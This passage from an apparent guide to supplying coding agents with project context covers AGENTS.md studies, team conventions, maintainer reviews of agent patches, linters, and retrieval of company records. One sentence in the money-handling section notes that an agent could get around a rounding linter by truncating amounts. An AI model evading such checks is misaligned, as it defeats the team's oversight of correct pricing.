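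Many of the original descriptions were too vague to use, and most of the changes came without tests. The researchers had an agent, Codex with GPT-5.2, write new descriptions and tests. They showed it the original solution and told it to describe the expected behaviour precisely without giving the solution away. They then inspected all the tasks and loosened the tests for 25 of them because those tests were too strict, such as by requiring one exact error message.

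Four agents tried each task once under each of three conditions: with no instruction file, with a file generated by the agent's own recommended command, and with the file that the project's developers had written. The developers' files averaged 641 words. These are the shares of tasks solved:

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
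| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The average was 2.4 percentage points higher with the developers' files and about 2 points lower with the generated files, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and p = 0.37). The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Much of the gain from the developers' files came from the weakest model, while Claude Code, the strongest agent without a file, did slightly worse with one. On 300 SWE-bench tasks, generated files changed the average by only half a point.

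An earlier version of the paper was more negative, and its conclusion still circulates. For example, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) cites the paper as showing that the files tend to reduce success, which the current results don't support.

One likely reason for the small effect is that the files repeat what an agent can read elsewhere. Eight of the 12 developer-written files contained an overview of the code, but agents given the files took no fewer steps to reach the code they had to change. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting the other documentation, including README files and example code, after generating the instruction files. The generated files then raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' own. The gain is small, and the test left out Claude Code because of the cost, but the result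 suggests that a generated file helps more in a company that has written little down than in a well-documented open-source project.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment with newer models, using Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Codex attempted 17 tasks from three Python projects, and Claude Code attempted 15 of them. The agents worked without any instructions, with the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with a set of wiki pages that they could open as needed. Each agent attempted each task three times per condition, for a total of 288 usable runs. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without instructions and 55.6% with either the file or the wiki. Codex passed 58.8% without instructions, 56.9% with the file and 52.9% with the wiki. Chance could easily produce differences of this size.

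Khatri looked at the attempts that failed only a few tests, where one more fact might have made the difference. In one, an agent built an entire optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it found the relevant rule in the code but applied it wrongly. Khatri concludes that agents fail because they lack skill rather than knowledge about the project. In 36 more runs on two of the near misses, the project's real AGENTS.md never turned a consistent failure into a success.

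That conclusion fits the optimisation bug, but some other cases are less clear. In one of the two near misses Khatri reran, the task was to renew a login token before it expired, and the agent renewed it only after a request had failed. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but a colleague could also have corrected it with one sentence, which a team could have written down. The experiment shows that three general-purpose AGENTS.md files did not contain what the agents lacked. Khatri acknowledges that a file written with the task in mind might still help.

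### Time, cost and the slow test suite

The files had little effect on success even though the agents followed them. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, agents used uv, a tool for managing Python projects, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They used project-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise.

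Agents given instruction files also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code, which made tasks more expensive. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. For Claude Code, a CTXBENCH task cost $1.15 without a file and $1.30 with the developers' file. Instructions about testing caused part of the increase. When the researchers removed them from the generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench, and its success rate did not change significantly.

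Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that the files save time. They had Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, attempt 124 changes of at most 100 lines each from 10 repositories, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without. With the file, the median time fell from 99 seconds to 70 (28.64%). The median amount of text the model wrote fell by 16.58%, while the amount it read hardly changed. They did not test whether the changes worked and checked only 50 of the results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, so some of the faster runs may have produced worse code.

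Khatri suggests that the earlier studies may disagree because their agents came from different companies and differ in which tasks they do poorly. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with a closely related model, and its costs rose. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, since one group measured money and the other measured time. The tasks also differed, as Lulla and colleagues chose very small changes and kept only projects whose files covered the architecture, the conventions and the purpose of the code. They suspect that such files save the agent some exploring, but Gloaguen and colleagues saw more exploring, so the question remains open.

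One of Khatri's three projects shows more directly how a file can save time. The AGENTS.md of opshin, a compiler, contains a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without instructions, 2.44 times with the AGENTS.md in the prompt, and 1.67 times with the same text as a wiki page. The average attempt took 45 minutes without instructions and 34 with either version. These averages come from only four or five tasks, Khatri noticed the pattern after the experiment, and Codex showed no such saving. But running a slow test suite less often would save time, and the number of test runs did fall along with the time.

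An instruction file's effect on an agent's speed probably depends on what the instructions ask for. An agent has less work to do if the file includes a warning about a slow test suite, and more if it includes a rule to run every check before finishing. The extra work may still be worthwhile if it catches mistakes that a benchmark's tests don't cover.

### What the task descriptions already supplied

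These experiments are small, with 12, three and 10 projects. Khatri calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take 120 to 200 tasks, and that an experiment with 17 tasks would often miss even a difference of 30 points. CTXBENCH is large enough to make a big effect unlikely, but not to rule out a gain of a few points. Both studies that measured task success used only Python, whose usual tools the models know well from training, and all three experiments used public code. The newest models in the two success studies, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, have since been superseded, so it is uncertain how much a file helps today's models solve tasks.

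For a company, the most serious limitation is that the task descriptions were rewritten. Gloaguen and colleagues checked their method by rewriting the SWE-bench descriptions in the same way. Without any instruction file, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 57.0% to 70.8% and the Qwen model's from 30.3% to 46.9%. Better descriptions therefore added about 15 percentage points, while no kind of instruction file changed the average by more than three.

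The rewriting made the benchmark fairer, since an agent can't guess what a hidden test requires. But it may also have supplied some of the information that an instruction file would have contained. If the online shop's task description already gave the order of the discounts and the 25% limit, an experiment would find that an AGENTS.md with the same two facts had no effect. If the agent got only the developer's original request, it might need that file to write code that charges customers the right price.

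The tasks in the other two experiments have a milder form of the same problem. Lulla and colleagues had a model write each task description from the finished change. Khatri used developers' own pull request descriptions, which are closer to real requests, but developers usually write them once they know the solution. So none of the three experiments measured how much an instruction file helps when a request gives as little detail as many real ones do.

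### The test command and what else belongs in the file

The shop's fast test command, the first of the five gaps in the checkout example, suits an instruction file well, and using it takes no judgement. Two sentences are enough: "Test the checkout with `make test-checkout`, which takes about a minute. The full suite takes forty minutes, so run it only before opening a pull request."

If the agent then skipped as many full test runs as Claude Code did on opshin with the AGENTS.md in its prompt, the shop would save about 50 minutes per task. But Claude Code still ran the full suite on opshin more than twice per attempt. A team that can't accept those runs should use a hook to block the slow command. It should also put the line in the project's top folder, because an agent may not load a file in a subfolder.

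For the rest of the file, Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that agents need and that the README does not already contain, such as unusual conventions. Anthropic's advice is similar. Its tool for trimming a CLAUDE.md proposes cutting folder layouts, dependency lists and architecture overviews, which the agent can work out from the code. It keeps pitfalls, reasons and conventions that differ from a tool's defaults. Multi-step procedures belong in skill files, which the agent loads only when a task requires them.

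Anthropic also recommends keeping each file under 200 lines, saying that agents follow longer files less well. There is little evidence for this. McMillan points out that nobody had tested such advice by changing one feature of a file at a time, and found that file structure had no detectable effect in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. Gloaguen and colleagues found that file length made no clear difference to success or cost.

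But writing more doesn't reliably help either. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had agents rebuild five small Python libraries from an AGENTS.md alone, using every combination of five kinds of instruction. Files with all five kinds did not reliably lead to better code. Rebuilding a library from scratch is an unusual task, but the result gives reason to doubt that a more complete file is always better.

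Once somebody has established the order of the discounts and the 25% limit, both can go into a file in the checkout folder. A short reason would help the next developer who wonders whether the limit still applies. It might also help the agent, although the effect of reasons on agents is still unknown.

A single team will rarely have enough comparable tasks to tell whether its instruction file raises the agent's success rate. It can more easily count how often the agent runs the slow test suite, or how often reviewers repeat a correction, before and after adding a line. If the line changes nothing the team can observe, the team can remove it.

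## Team conventions and whether work is accepted

Reviewers often correct code that already works. In many teams, a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, must read each change before merging it into the main version of the program. The maintainer wants the change to pass the tests and also to follow the team's conventions, which are agreed ways of doing things that neither the programming language nor the tests enforce.

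*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jsonschema, a C++ program. The task was to create a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning the program prints. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and printed the rest directly. Users see the same text either way. But if the team later changes the helper, for instance to write warnings to a file, the remaining lines will go to the wrong place. Under the grading criteria, this is a reason to refuse the change.

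Sometimes a reviewer also knows about a fault that the tests miss. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django bug that produced duplicate database results. A developer removed the duplicates by adding a call to `distinct()`. The fix passed the tests and the project accepted it, but later took it out because it did not work properly with PostgreSQL. Nearly ten years later, reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different one. When Yu and colleagues gave the bug to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it used `distinct()` and passed every SWE-bench test.

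### Kinds of convention

Conventions differ in what they govern and in how easily an outsider can discover them. The style, tooling and process examples below come from *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which collected 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of 12 open-source Python projects. The structural example comes from *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an account of building a product at OpenAI.

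| Kind | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Which of several equivalent forms to write | Django's tests check true-or-false values with `assertIs`, not `assertTrue` |
| Structure | Where code belongs and what it may depend on | Dependencies between the layers of OpenAI's product may run in one direction only |
| Tooling | Which programs build, format and check the code | Django code must pass five named checking tools |
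| Process | How to test, submit and release a change | Astropy wants a changelog entry, and Django wants contributors to disclose their use of AI |
| Unstated quality standards | What a reviewer considers good work | In jsonschema, every line of a warning goes through the helper |

Knowing how good Python projects usually work does not answer these questions. Only 12 of the 823 rules closely resembled a rule in another project, although comparing them by wording probably missed some matches. Projects' rules can also conflict, as when Django requires an issue number in the message that accompanies a change and Flask forbids one.

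### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed the tests

For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR did not tell them who had written each patch, and asked them to overlook missing tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the same projects had merged.

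The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so reviewers differ in what they will accept. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Before this adjustment, the models scored on average 35 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. After it, the gap was still 24 points, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

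The maintainers rejected some patches mainly because they did not fix the problem, others because they broke other code, and others because of poor quality, which included ignoring the project's standards. So conventions explain only part of the gap, and they mattered more for some models than for others. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 produced much lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

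METR does not conclude that agents cannot meet the maintainers' standards. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after review. The projects' automatic checks were also not running, and in practice they would have caught some faults before a maintainer saw them.

Newer models still have this problem on harder tests. More than 20 maintainers wrote FrontierCode's 150 tasks and listed the failures that would make them refuse a solution. A solution with any of these failures scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent. They chose difficult tasks, so the scores are a poor guide to routine work. Cognition has since revised the benchmark, and one change gives zero to runs that made unfair use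 of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. *sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether agents can act like very senior engineers, found in November 2026 that the strongest pass only about half their attempts. More than half of its pass-or-fail criteria concern something other than whether the code works.

### Why projects turn down agents' pull requests

Outside experiments, agents' pull requests often fail for more mundane reasons. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 of them in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The projects merged 71.5% overall, ranging from 82.6% for Codex to 43.0% for GitHub Copilot. They merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. The researchers then selected 600 unmerged pull requests to read, but 38 were no longer available.

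| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No person reviewed it | 228 |
| It duplicated other work | 142 |
| It failed the project's automatic checks or tests | 99 |
| The code was wrong or incomplete | 34 |
| The project did not want the feature | 24 |
| It contained only set-up or test material | 13 |
| Other reasons, such as licensing or ignored instructions | 22 |

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied only pull requests on which a person had commented. In a sample of 353 rejected ones, they attributed 35.7% of the rejections to the agent, because tests failed or a reviewer wrote that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection, so broken conventions may have played a larger part than the recorded reasons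 indicate.

Conventions are easier to see in accepted work. Reviewers had to ask for revisions or edit the code directly in 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests. Peralta and colleagues found that these corrections commonly concerned missing tests, the configuration of automatic checks or the project's conventions, rather than the core of the change. A broken convention therefore seems more likely to take up some of a reviewer's time than to get the whole pull request rejected.

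*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) identifies some reasons for rejection that appeared only with agents. One was that the agent could not reach private data or another repository it needed. Another, which better formatting would not fix, was that the maintainers did not trust AI-generated code that nobody had properly reviewed. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects merged 475 of 567 pull requests by agents (84%) and 516 of 567 by people (91%).

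These merge rates look much better than METR's results, but the two aren't directly comparable because METR counted a request for changes to the first version as a refusal, while the pull request studies count the final outcome. Developers also choose which work to give an agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) points out that many agent pull requests come from the accounts of developers who often work on the project and can correct a mistake before anyone else sees it. All of these studies used public projects, so rejection rates inside companies may differ.

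### Copying, reading and automatic checks

An agent can pick up a convention by copying the code around it, by reading a rule, or by running into an automatic check that rejects its work. Dang and colleagues provide evidence on the first two. They extended the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks so that agents also had to prepare a complete pull request, and wrote a small program to check each of the 823 rules. Four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) attempted the tasks in two harnesses. In one condition the agents got links to the project's documentation and an instruction to consult it. In the other, they got a local file with all the rules. These are the shares of applicable rules that agents followed in OpenHands, one of the harnesses, for six of the eight categories:

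| Category of rule | Links to documentation | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Commits and their messages | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Code checks | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Pull request and release information | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Use of AI | 20.6% | 30.7% |

The agents did well on style even though they rarely read the rules. Dang and colleagues credit the models' training on similar code, and copying from neighbouring files probably helped. Copying fails when the neighbouring code is bad or out of date. Teams seldom rewrite all their existing code when they change a convention, so an abandoned pattern may still be the most common one in the project. Lopopolo reports that Codex copied poor patterns as well as good ones, and each copy of a poor pattern gives the next agent another bad example.

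An agent also can't copy code it hasn't opened. Farrag analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change, which is probably an undercount. In one case, an agent had documented a function and the reviewer pointed to a more commonly used version of it. Comments on people's pull requests showed a similar pattern, with reviewers naming outside code more often in larger projects.

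The first obstacle to following a written rule is finding it. When agents had only links to the documentation, they tried to open it in 28.9% of runs and retrieved some of the rules in 12.6%. When they had the documentation as a local file, they opened it in 91.6% of runs but still broke about a third of the rules that applied. The local file helped most with short, concrete rules about commit messages. Agents mostly failed to disclose their use of AI, even when they had the rule requiring it.

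These figures are approximate, partly because many of the checking programs only roughly test their rule. Human reviewers accepted 87% of a sample. The rules also come from current documentation while the tasks use older code, so an agent that copied the surrounding code could break a rule newer than that code. None of the four models is among the strongest available in December 2026.

Agents also often broke design rules they had been given. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), agents received constraints taken from real code reviews, but 221 of their 644 working repairs (34%) failed to meet them. Yu and colleagues found that giving agents the relevant design rules reduced the violation rate by at most 6.35 percentage points, and it stayed above 30%.

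An automatic check works even if the agent never found the rule or has forgotten it. A linter, for example, inspects code for forbidden patterns without running it and reports any it finds as errors, which the harness adds to the agent's prompt. If the error message explains the repair, the agent gets the rule when it needs it, corrects the code and runs the linter again. This probably explains much of why agents followed more rules when ContextCov turned the rules into checks. However, the check must be able to stop the change. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes such a gate from an advisory review, which can record an objection without stopping the change.

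Many rules can't become checks. Dang and colleagues extracted 1,759 rules from the projects' documentation, and only 989 concerned something a program could inspect after an agent's run. A check may also test the form of a rule and miss its purpose. A linter that looked for `LOG_WARNING()` next to each warning would have accepted Claude's version, just as the compiler accepted the empty stand-ins in the Bun port. And if the team abandons a rule but forgets to remove its check, every agent will keep following the rule.

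### Harness engineering at OpenAI

Lopopolo describes the best-known attempt to run a project mainly on checks and written knowledge. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and decided that people would write no code. Three engineers, later seven, gave tasks to Codex. They used the term "harness engineering" for building what surrounds the agent, including its tools, documents and checks. After five months, they had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests.

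The team first tried one large AGENTS.md, but it took up context the agent needed for the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that directs the agent to a folder of design documents, product descriptions and plans with records of decisions. Codex had no access to decisions made in chat or kept in someone's head, so the team recorded them in the repository.

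The team then had Codex write linters for the most important rules, such as layer order, naming and maximum file size. The error messages include instructions for fixing the problem. The team might first add a reviewer's correction to a document. If that was not enough, they turned the rule into a check.

Even so, poor patterns spread, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning them up. Later they wrote down principles and had agents regularly look for departures from them and propose small fixes. A person could review most of these fixes in under a minute.

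The account reports output as lines of code, 3.5 merged pull requests per engineer per day, and hundreds of internal users. The team itself estimated that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Lopopolo does not report how often agents broke a rule before and after it became a check, how many faults reached users, or how a similar team did without the checks. The number of merged pull requests is also poor evidence of quality, because human review was optional and agents often merged their own work.

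OpenAI sells Codex, so it has a reason to publicise a success. The project was also new, whereas a company with ten years of code would have to decide what to do about thousands of existing violations before it could switch on a strict linter. Lopopolo warns against assuming the results will carry over to other projects without a similar investment, and does not know whether the design will stay coherent over several years. A commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, argues that such systems can make only part of developers' experience explicit and should direct human attention where it matters most.

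### Whether stronger models will infer the conventions

Models can already learn some of a team's conventions from its code, and stronger models could learn more, so all this work may look temporary. The agents in Dang and colleagues' experiment followed most style rules without reading them, and maintainers in METR's study saw code quality improve from one Claude model to the next. A good model can also check a project's history to see which pattern is newer.

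Models that solve more tasks don't necessarily follow conventions better. In one of Yu and colleagues' comparisons, models differed widely in how many tests they passed, but the share of their solutions that met the design rules varied by no more than 12 percentage points. All the models missed many of the same rules. A language model judged the solutions, and newer models may do better. In Dang and colleagues' more recent experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 94% of the tasks in OpenHands but followed only 64% of the rules when it had to look for them.

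No improvement in models will make code a complete guide to what a team wants, because code shows what people did, which may not be what they want now. If the whole project does something one way, a strong model will probably infer the rule, so the team need not write it down. But if the project contains two patterns, the newer one may be the new rule or just one developer's preference.

### The rule for handling money

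The online shop's rule is to store whole cents and round once, at the end. Suppose a customer buys three items at €3.33 each with the 10% loyalty discount. Code that discounts and rounds each item separately charges €3.00 three times, or €9.00. Code that follows the rule takes 10% off the €9.99 total and rounds the resulting €8.991 to €8.99.

An agent can infer most of this from the code. The newer files store prices as whole numbers with names like `price_cents` and round in a single place, while the files that round each item are years old. A strong model would probably guess which convention the team is adopting.

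A coding agent cannot tell from the code alone whether an old file is a leftover or a deliberate exception. For example, invoice code might round each item because the accountants want the printed lines to add up to the printed total. The agent also can't know whether the team wants it to convert an old file to the current convention while adding a new discount. Some maintainers would welcome the clean-up, while others would reject a change that edits more than it needs to.

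The team can settle both questions in a few lines of the instruction file. It can then add a linter rule that rejects rounding anywhere in the checkout except in one function, with the message "Do not round here. Pass the exact amount to `final_total()`, which rounds once. Invoices are exempt." An agent could still get around the rule by cutting off the fraction without calling a rounding function, so the team should also add a test that expects €8.99 for the three items. If the team also converts the old checkout files, an agent that copies the surrounding code will copy the right pattern.

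## Finding internal documents, past discussions and unwritten knowledge

A coding agent can learn a convention that the code repeats, but many decisions leave no pattern in the code. The online shop's team settled the order of its two discounts in a chat thread before any code depended on it, so an agent that reads every file in the repository still won't know the order. The agent has to search the company's other records, which works only for decisions that somebody wrote down.

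### How an agent finds one message in a chat archive

Suppose the thread is three years old, from when the team was thinking about letting customers combine the discounts. A developer suggested taking the percentage off first, but the pricing manager ended the discussion by writing "No, voucher first, then points." The team then shelved the feature.

To reach the thread, the agent needs a connection to the chat system, often through MCP. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, describes MCP as a protocol between clients, such as chatbots and code editors, and servers, which offer data, files and tools. Here the harness is the client and the chat system has a server. The server sends the harness a list of tools with their names, descriptions and required inputs, and the harness puts the list into the prompt. The model can then request a message search as it would any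 other tool.

The server then has to establish on whose behalf the agent is searching and what that person may read. On freeCodeCamp, an engineer who builds lending software describes a documentation server that gives agents the same permissions as the person running them. This is a sensible default, but it means two developers' agents can get different answers to the same question. If the discount thread is in the pricing team's private channel, a developer's agent may get an empty list, just as it would if the thread did not exist. The agent should therefore report that it found no rule, rather than that no rule exists.

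Next, the agent must choose its search words. A search for "coupon loyalty order" fails if the chat system only matches words, because the people in the thread wrote "voucher" and "points". Semantic search can still find the thread. It uses a model to turn the query and each message into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning, and returns the messages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The agent can also try a dozen wordings in a minute. According to InfoQ, LinkedIn's agents can draw on document search, pull request history and semantic indexes of the code.

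The search may match hundreds of messages about vouchers, and the agent will probably look at only the first few. The pricing manager's reply is easy to miss because it is short and old and contains neither "discount" nor "order". More elaborate software around the model does not reliably help. *ContextBench* (2026), which tests how well agents retrieve the code they need, found that sophisticated harnesses did not necessarily retrieve it better. The form of access can matter more. In the SlackBench tests, agents did better with chat history stored as ordinary files than with Slack's own search tools.

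A search often returns a single message, so the agent has to load the rest of the thread. If the team went on to reject a developer's opening suggestion, an agent that reads only the suggestion will learn the opposite of what the team decided. Thoughtworks describes a similar failure, in which an agent reads a policy but misses an exception to it.

Finally, the agent has to judge whether the passage applies. *Take It From Here* (2026), a benchmark in which agents take over a project from its message history, instructs the agent to first pick out the past requirements that bear on the task and cite the messages they come from. The agent must then work out which of them were still valid just before the new request, allowing for later changes, removals and limits of scope. It may act only if the evidence leads to a single result, and otherwise must ask for clarification.

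In the shop, the agent would check that nobody reversed the decision later and that "voucher" and "points" mean the coupon and the loyalty discount. It could then apply the coupon first and link to the thread in its pull request so the reviewer can check how it interpreted the discussion. But the thread does not mention the 25% limit, so customers with small baskets would still pay too little.

None of this happens unless the agent decides to search. A careful agent might search after noticing that the two orders give different prices, but the team can make a search much more likely by adding one line to the instruction file: "Pricing decisions are in the #pricing channel. Search it before changing how discounts work."

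### What to load at the start and what to look up

The distinction between codified and ambient context, which Thoughtworks credits to Birgitta Böckeler, helps teams decide how an agent should get each kind. The team usually knows when an agent will need a piece of codified context, such as a skill file, so the harness can load it at the start or at a fixed point in the work. The agent has to search ambient context, such as a hundred thousand chat messages, because nobody can tell in advance which messages will matter.

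The great advantage of loading everything at the start is that the agent doesn't have to look for it. When Dang and colleagues' agents had only links, they usually didn't follow them. But loaded text takes up space in the context window whether or not the task needs it. Bakal argues that larger context windows only delay "context rot", the decline in a model's accuracy as the window fills up.

Tool descriptions also take up space in the context window. Thoughtworks points out that if a company connects hundreds of internal systems and the harness loads every description, much of the window is full before the agent starts work. The usual solution is to give the agent a few general tools for finding the others. In talk notes published by the Agentic AI Foundation, an engineer from Coursehero says that such a setup gives agents access to more than 500 tools while using about 1,500 tokens.

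Thoughtworks recommends giving an agent the essentials first, plus enough information to find the rest. The agent should see a folder's conventions when it opens that folder, and a policy when it is about to make a decision the policy covers. Many teams already work this way. Participants in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* reported keeping the context short and task-specific, and adding information only when the agent needed it.

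In the only direct comparison of the two approaches, Khatri's agents solved about as many tasks with the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt as with a wiki they could consult, even though the wiki was about ten times as long as the AGENTS.md in one of the three projects and about 18 times as long in another. But the experiment was small and used public code, so it gives little guidance on a company archive, which would not fit into the prompt anyway.

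### LinkedIn's playbooks and tools

LinkedIn's Contextual Agent Playbooks and Tools (CAPT) is one of the best-documented systems for giving agents company knowledge. ZenML's *Contextual Agent Playbooks and Tools* (2026), a summary of LinkedIn's own account, describes CAPT as an MCP server that runs on each engineer's laptop and works with any coding agent that supports MCP. LinkedIn launched it in early 2025, and by January 2026 more than 1,000 engineers were using it regularly.

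CAPT originally grouped its tools by area, such as data analysis or debugging, and engineers chose which groups to load. This stopped working when a task involved more than one area. LinkedIn then put all the tools behind a few general ones. The agent looks up tools by tag, such as "logs" or "deployments", reads how a promising one works, and runs it. This adds a few seconds to each lookup, but LinkedIn can add thousands of tools without filling the context window. When a tool first needs the engineer's login for an outside system, CAPT starts the login and saves the credential in the laptop's secure storage.

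The other half of the system consists of playbooks, procedures that an agent can follow. Each has a purpose, a list of inputs, references to relevant files and step-by-step instructions. One playbook is for removing the losing version of a feature from the code after an A/B test, an experiment in which different users get different versions. Previously, only a few experts at LinkedIn could do this safely. Now an agent can do it for any team by following the playbook, which combines the experiment system, code search and the experts' instructions. Platform teams maintain the playbooks that everyone needs, and other teams keep their own next to their code.

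In the conference talk *Context Engineering at LinkedIn* (Prakash, 2026), a LinkedIn engineer said employees had written more than 500 procedures. InfoQ's summary of the talk reports over 600 automated workflows and a 20% gain in productivity with no loss of reliability, but it doesn't define productivity or explain how LinkedIn measured the gain. The 20% figure could come from finished work, time saved or a survey, which are very different kinds of evidence. Developers' own estimates, for example, were badly wrong in METR's first trial.

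LinkedIn also reports that the first investigation of a customer's problem takes about 70% less time in many areas. This is easy to explain, because a playbook has the agent read the ticket, collect the logs, search for similar incidents and write a summary, which an engineer used to do by hand. But ZenML notes that LinkedIn's figures seem to come from particular uses rather than controlled experiments. CAPT records when each tool ran, in which repository and whether it succeeded. LinkedIn can use those records to see which playbooks people use and which often fail, but not how long the work would have taken without the playbooks.

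### Meta's guides to a data pipeline

LinkedIn mostly relied on people to write down their procedures. Meta (2026) had agents write guides to a large data-processing pipeline with more than 4,100 files in three programming languages. Before that, guides covered only about 5% of the pipeline's modules (larger units of code) and about 50 of its files. Agents often guessed wrongly and produced code that compiled but contained subtle errors. For example, two modes of the pipeline used different field names for the same operation, and an agent that swapped them got wrong output without any error message.

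Meta used more than 50 specialised agents. Two explored the code, and 11 then read every file and answered five questions about each module:

- What does the module configure?
- How do people usually modify it?
- Which patterns that are not obvious cause a build to fail?
- Which other modules does it depend on?
- What do the comments contain that the documentation lacks?

Two more agents turned the answers into guides. Other agents reviewed the guides in three rounds, corrected them, tested them on more than 55 sample requests and filled the remaining gaps. This produced 59 guides of 25 to 35 lines each. Each guide contains commands to copy, the three to five most important files, non-obvious patterns and links to related guides. Automated jobs check the guides every few weeks and repair broken references.

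The agents found more than 50 undocumented patterns. For example, dozens of values were marked "deprecated", which normally means that a developer may eventually delete them, but the system still needed them to read data in older formats. An agent tidying up the code might well have removed them.

Meta writes that this knowledge had previously existed only in engineers' heads. But the agents worked from the code and its comments, so whatever they found had left some trace there. The method is good for assembling facts scattered over thousands of files, which few engineers would have the patience to do, but it could not have found the shop's 25% limit.

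On six test tasks, agents with the guides used about 40% fewer tool calls and tokens. Meta does not report whether they completed the tasks correctly more often. It does report that planning a complex change now takes about 30 minutes, down from about two days of research and consultation. The reviewing agents' scores for the guides rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5, but these scores are models' ratings of other models' work.

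Meta says generated instruction files did poorly in academic research because the studies used well-known public projects, which models already know from training. Gloaguen and colleagues provide some support for this, as they found that generated files helped slightly once the researchers had deleted a project's other documentation. Their results are later and less negative than the ones Meta refers to. Meta also has its agents load a guide only when it is relevant. At about 1,000 tokens each, all 59 guides would fill around 6% of a one-million-token window. The post gives a figure of 0.1%, which would be about right for a single guide.

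### Recording what nobody has written down

Search can't find knowledge that nobody has written down, so somebody has to ask the person who has it. Recording the answer can save others from having to ask again, but the developers in the older Microsoft studies rarely did so.

*Lore* (2026) proposes recording the reasons for decisions in commit messages, the notes developers already have to write for each recorded change to the code. Architecture decision records cover large choices, such as which database to use, but usually omit small ones, such as why a function retries three times after an error. Small decisions are far more numerous, and teams lose them more often. A commit message also stays attached to the change it explains. The shop's developers could have used one for any code they wrote for discounts, but the decision in the chat thread came before there was a change to attach it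 to.

A model can also draft the record from a conversation. In an evaluation of *GADR* (2026), an agent wrote 17 decision records from the transcripts of five groups' meetings. Senior developers listed 23 decisions from the same transcripts, and the agent's records covered about 18 of them. The agent did best with decisions that people had stated explicitly, and it sometimes missed smaller ones. It also recorded some tentative discussions as accepted decisions. In a meeting about the shop's discounts, this mistake could turn the developer's first suggestion into official policy. Someone who attended the meeting should therefore confirm each record before agents can use it.

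Some Thoughtworks teams have an agent maintain a shared knowledge base. The agent reads the raw material without changing it and writes linked notes in a fixed format that the whole team and its agents can consult, so developers don't each have to keep their own collection. Thoughtworks warns that teams tend to trust such notes too readily, and the notes then gradually become inaccurate.

All of these methods depend on someone having said or written the information. Perhaps nobody at the shop has ever mentioned the 25% limit, because the pricing manager has just turned down every promotion that exceeded it. The quickest way to record such a rule is to ask about it when a task depends on it, then save the answer with the name of the person who gave it, the date and the reason.

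### Skill files and who should write them

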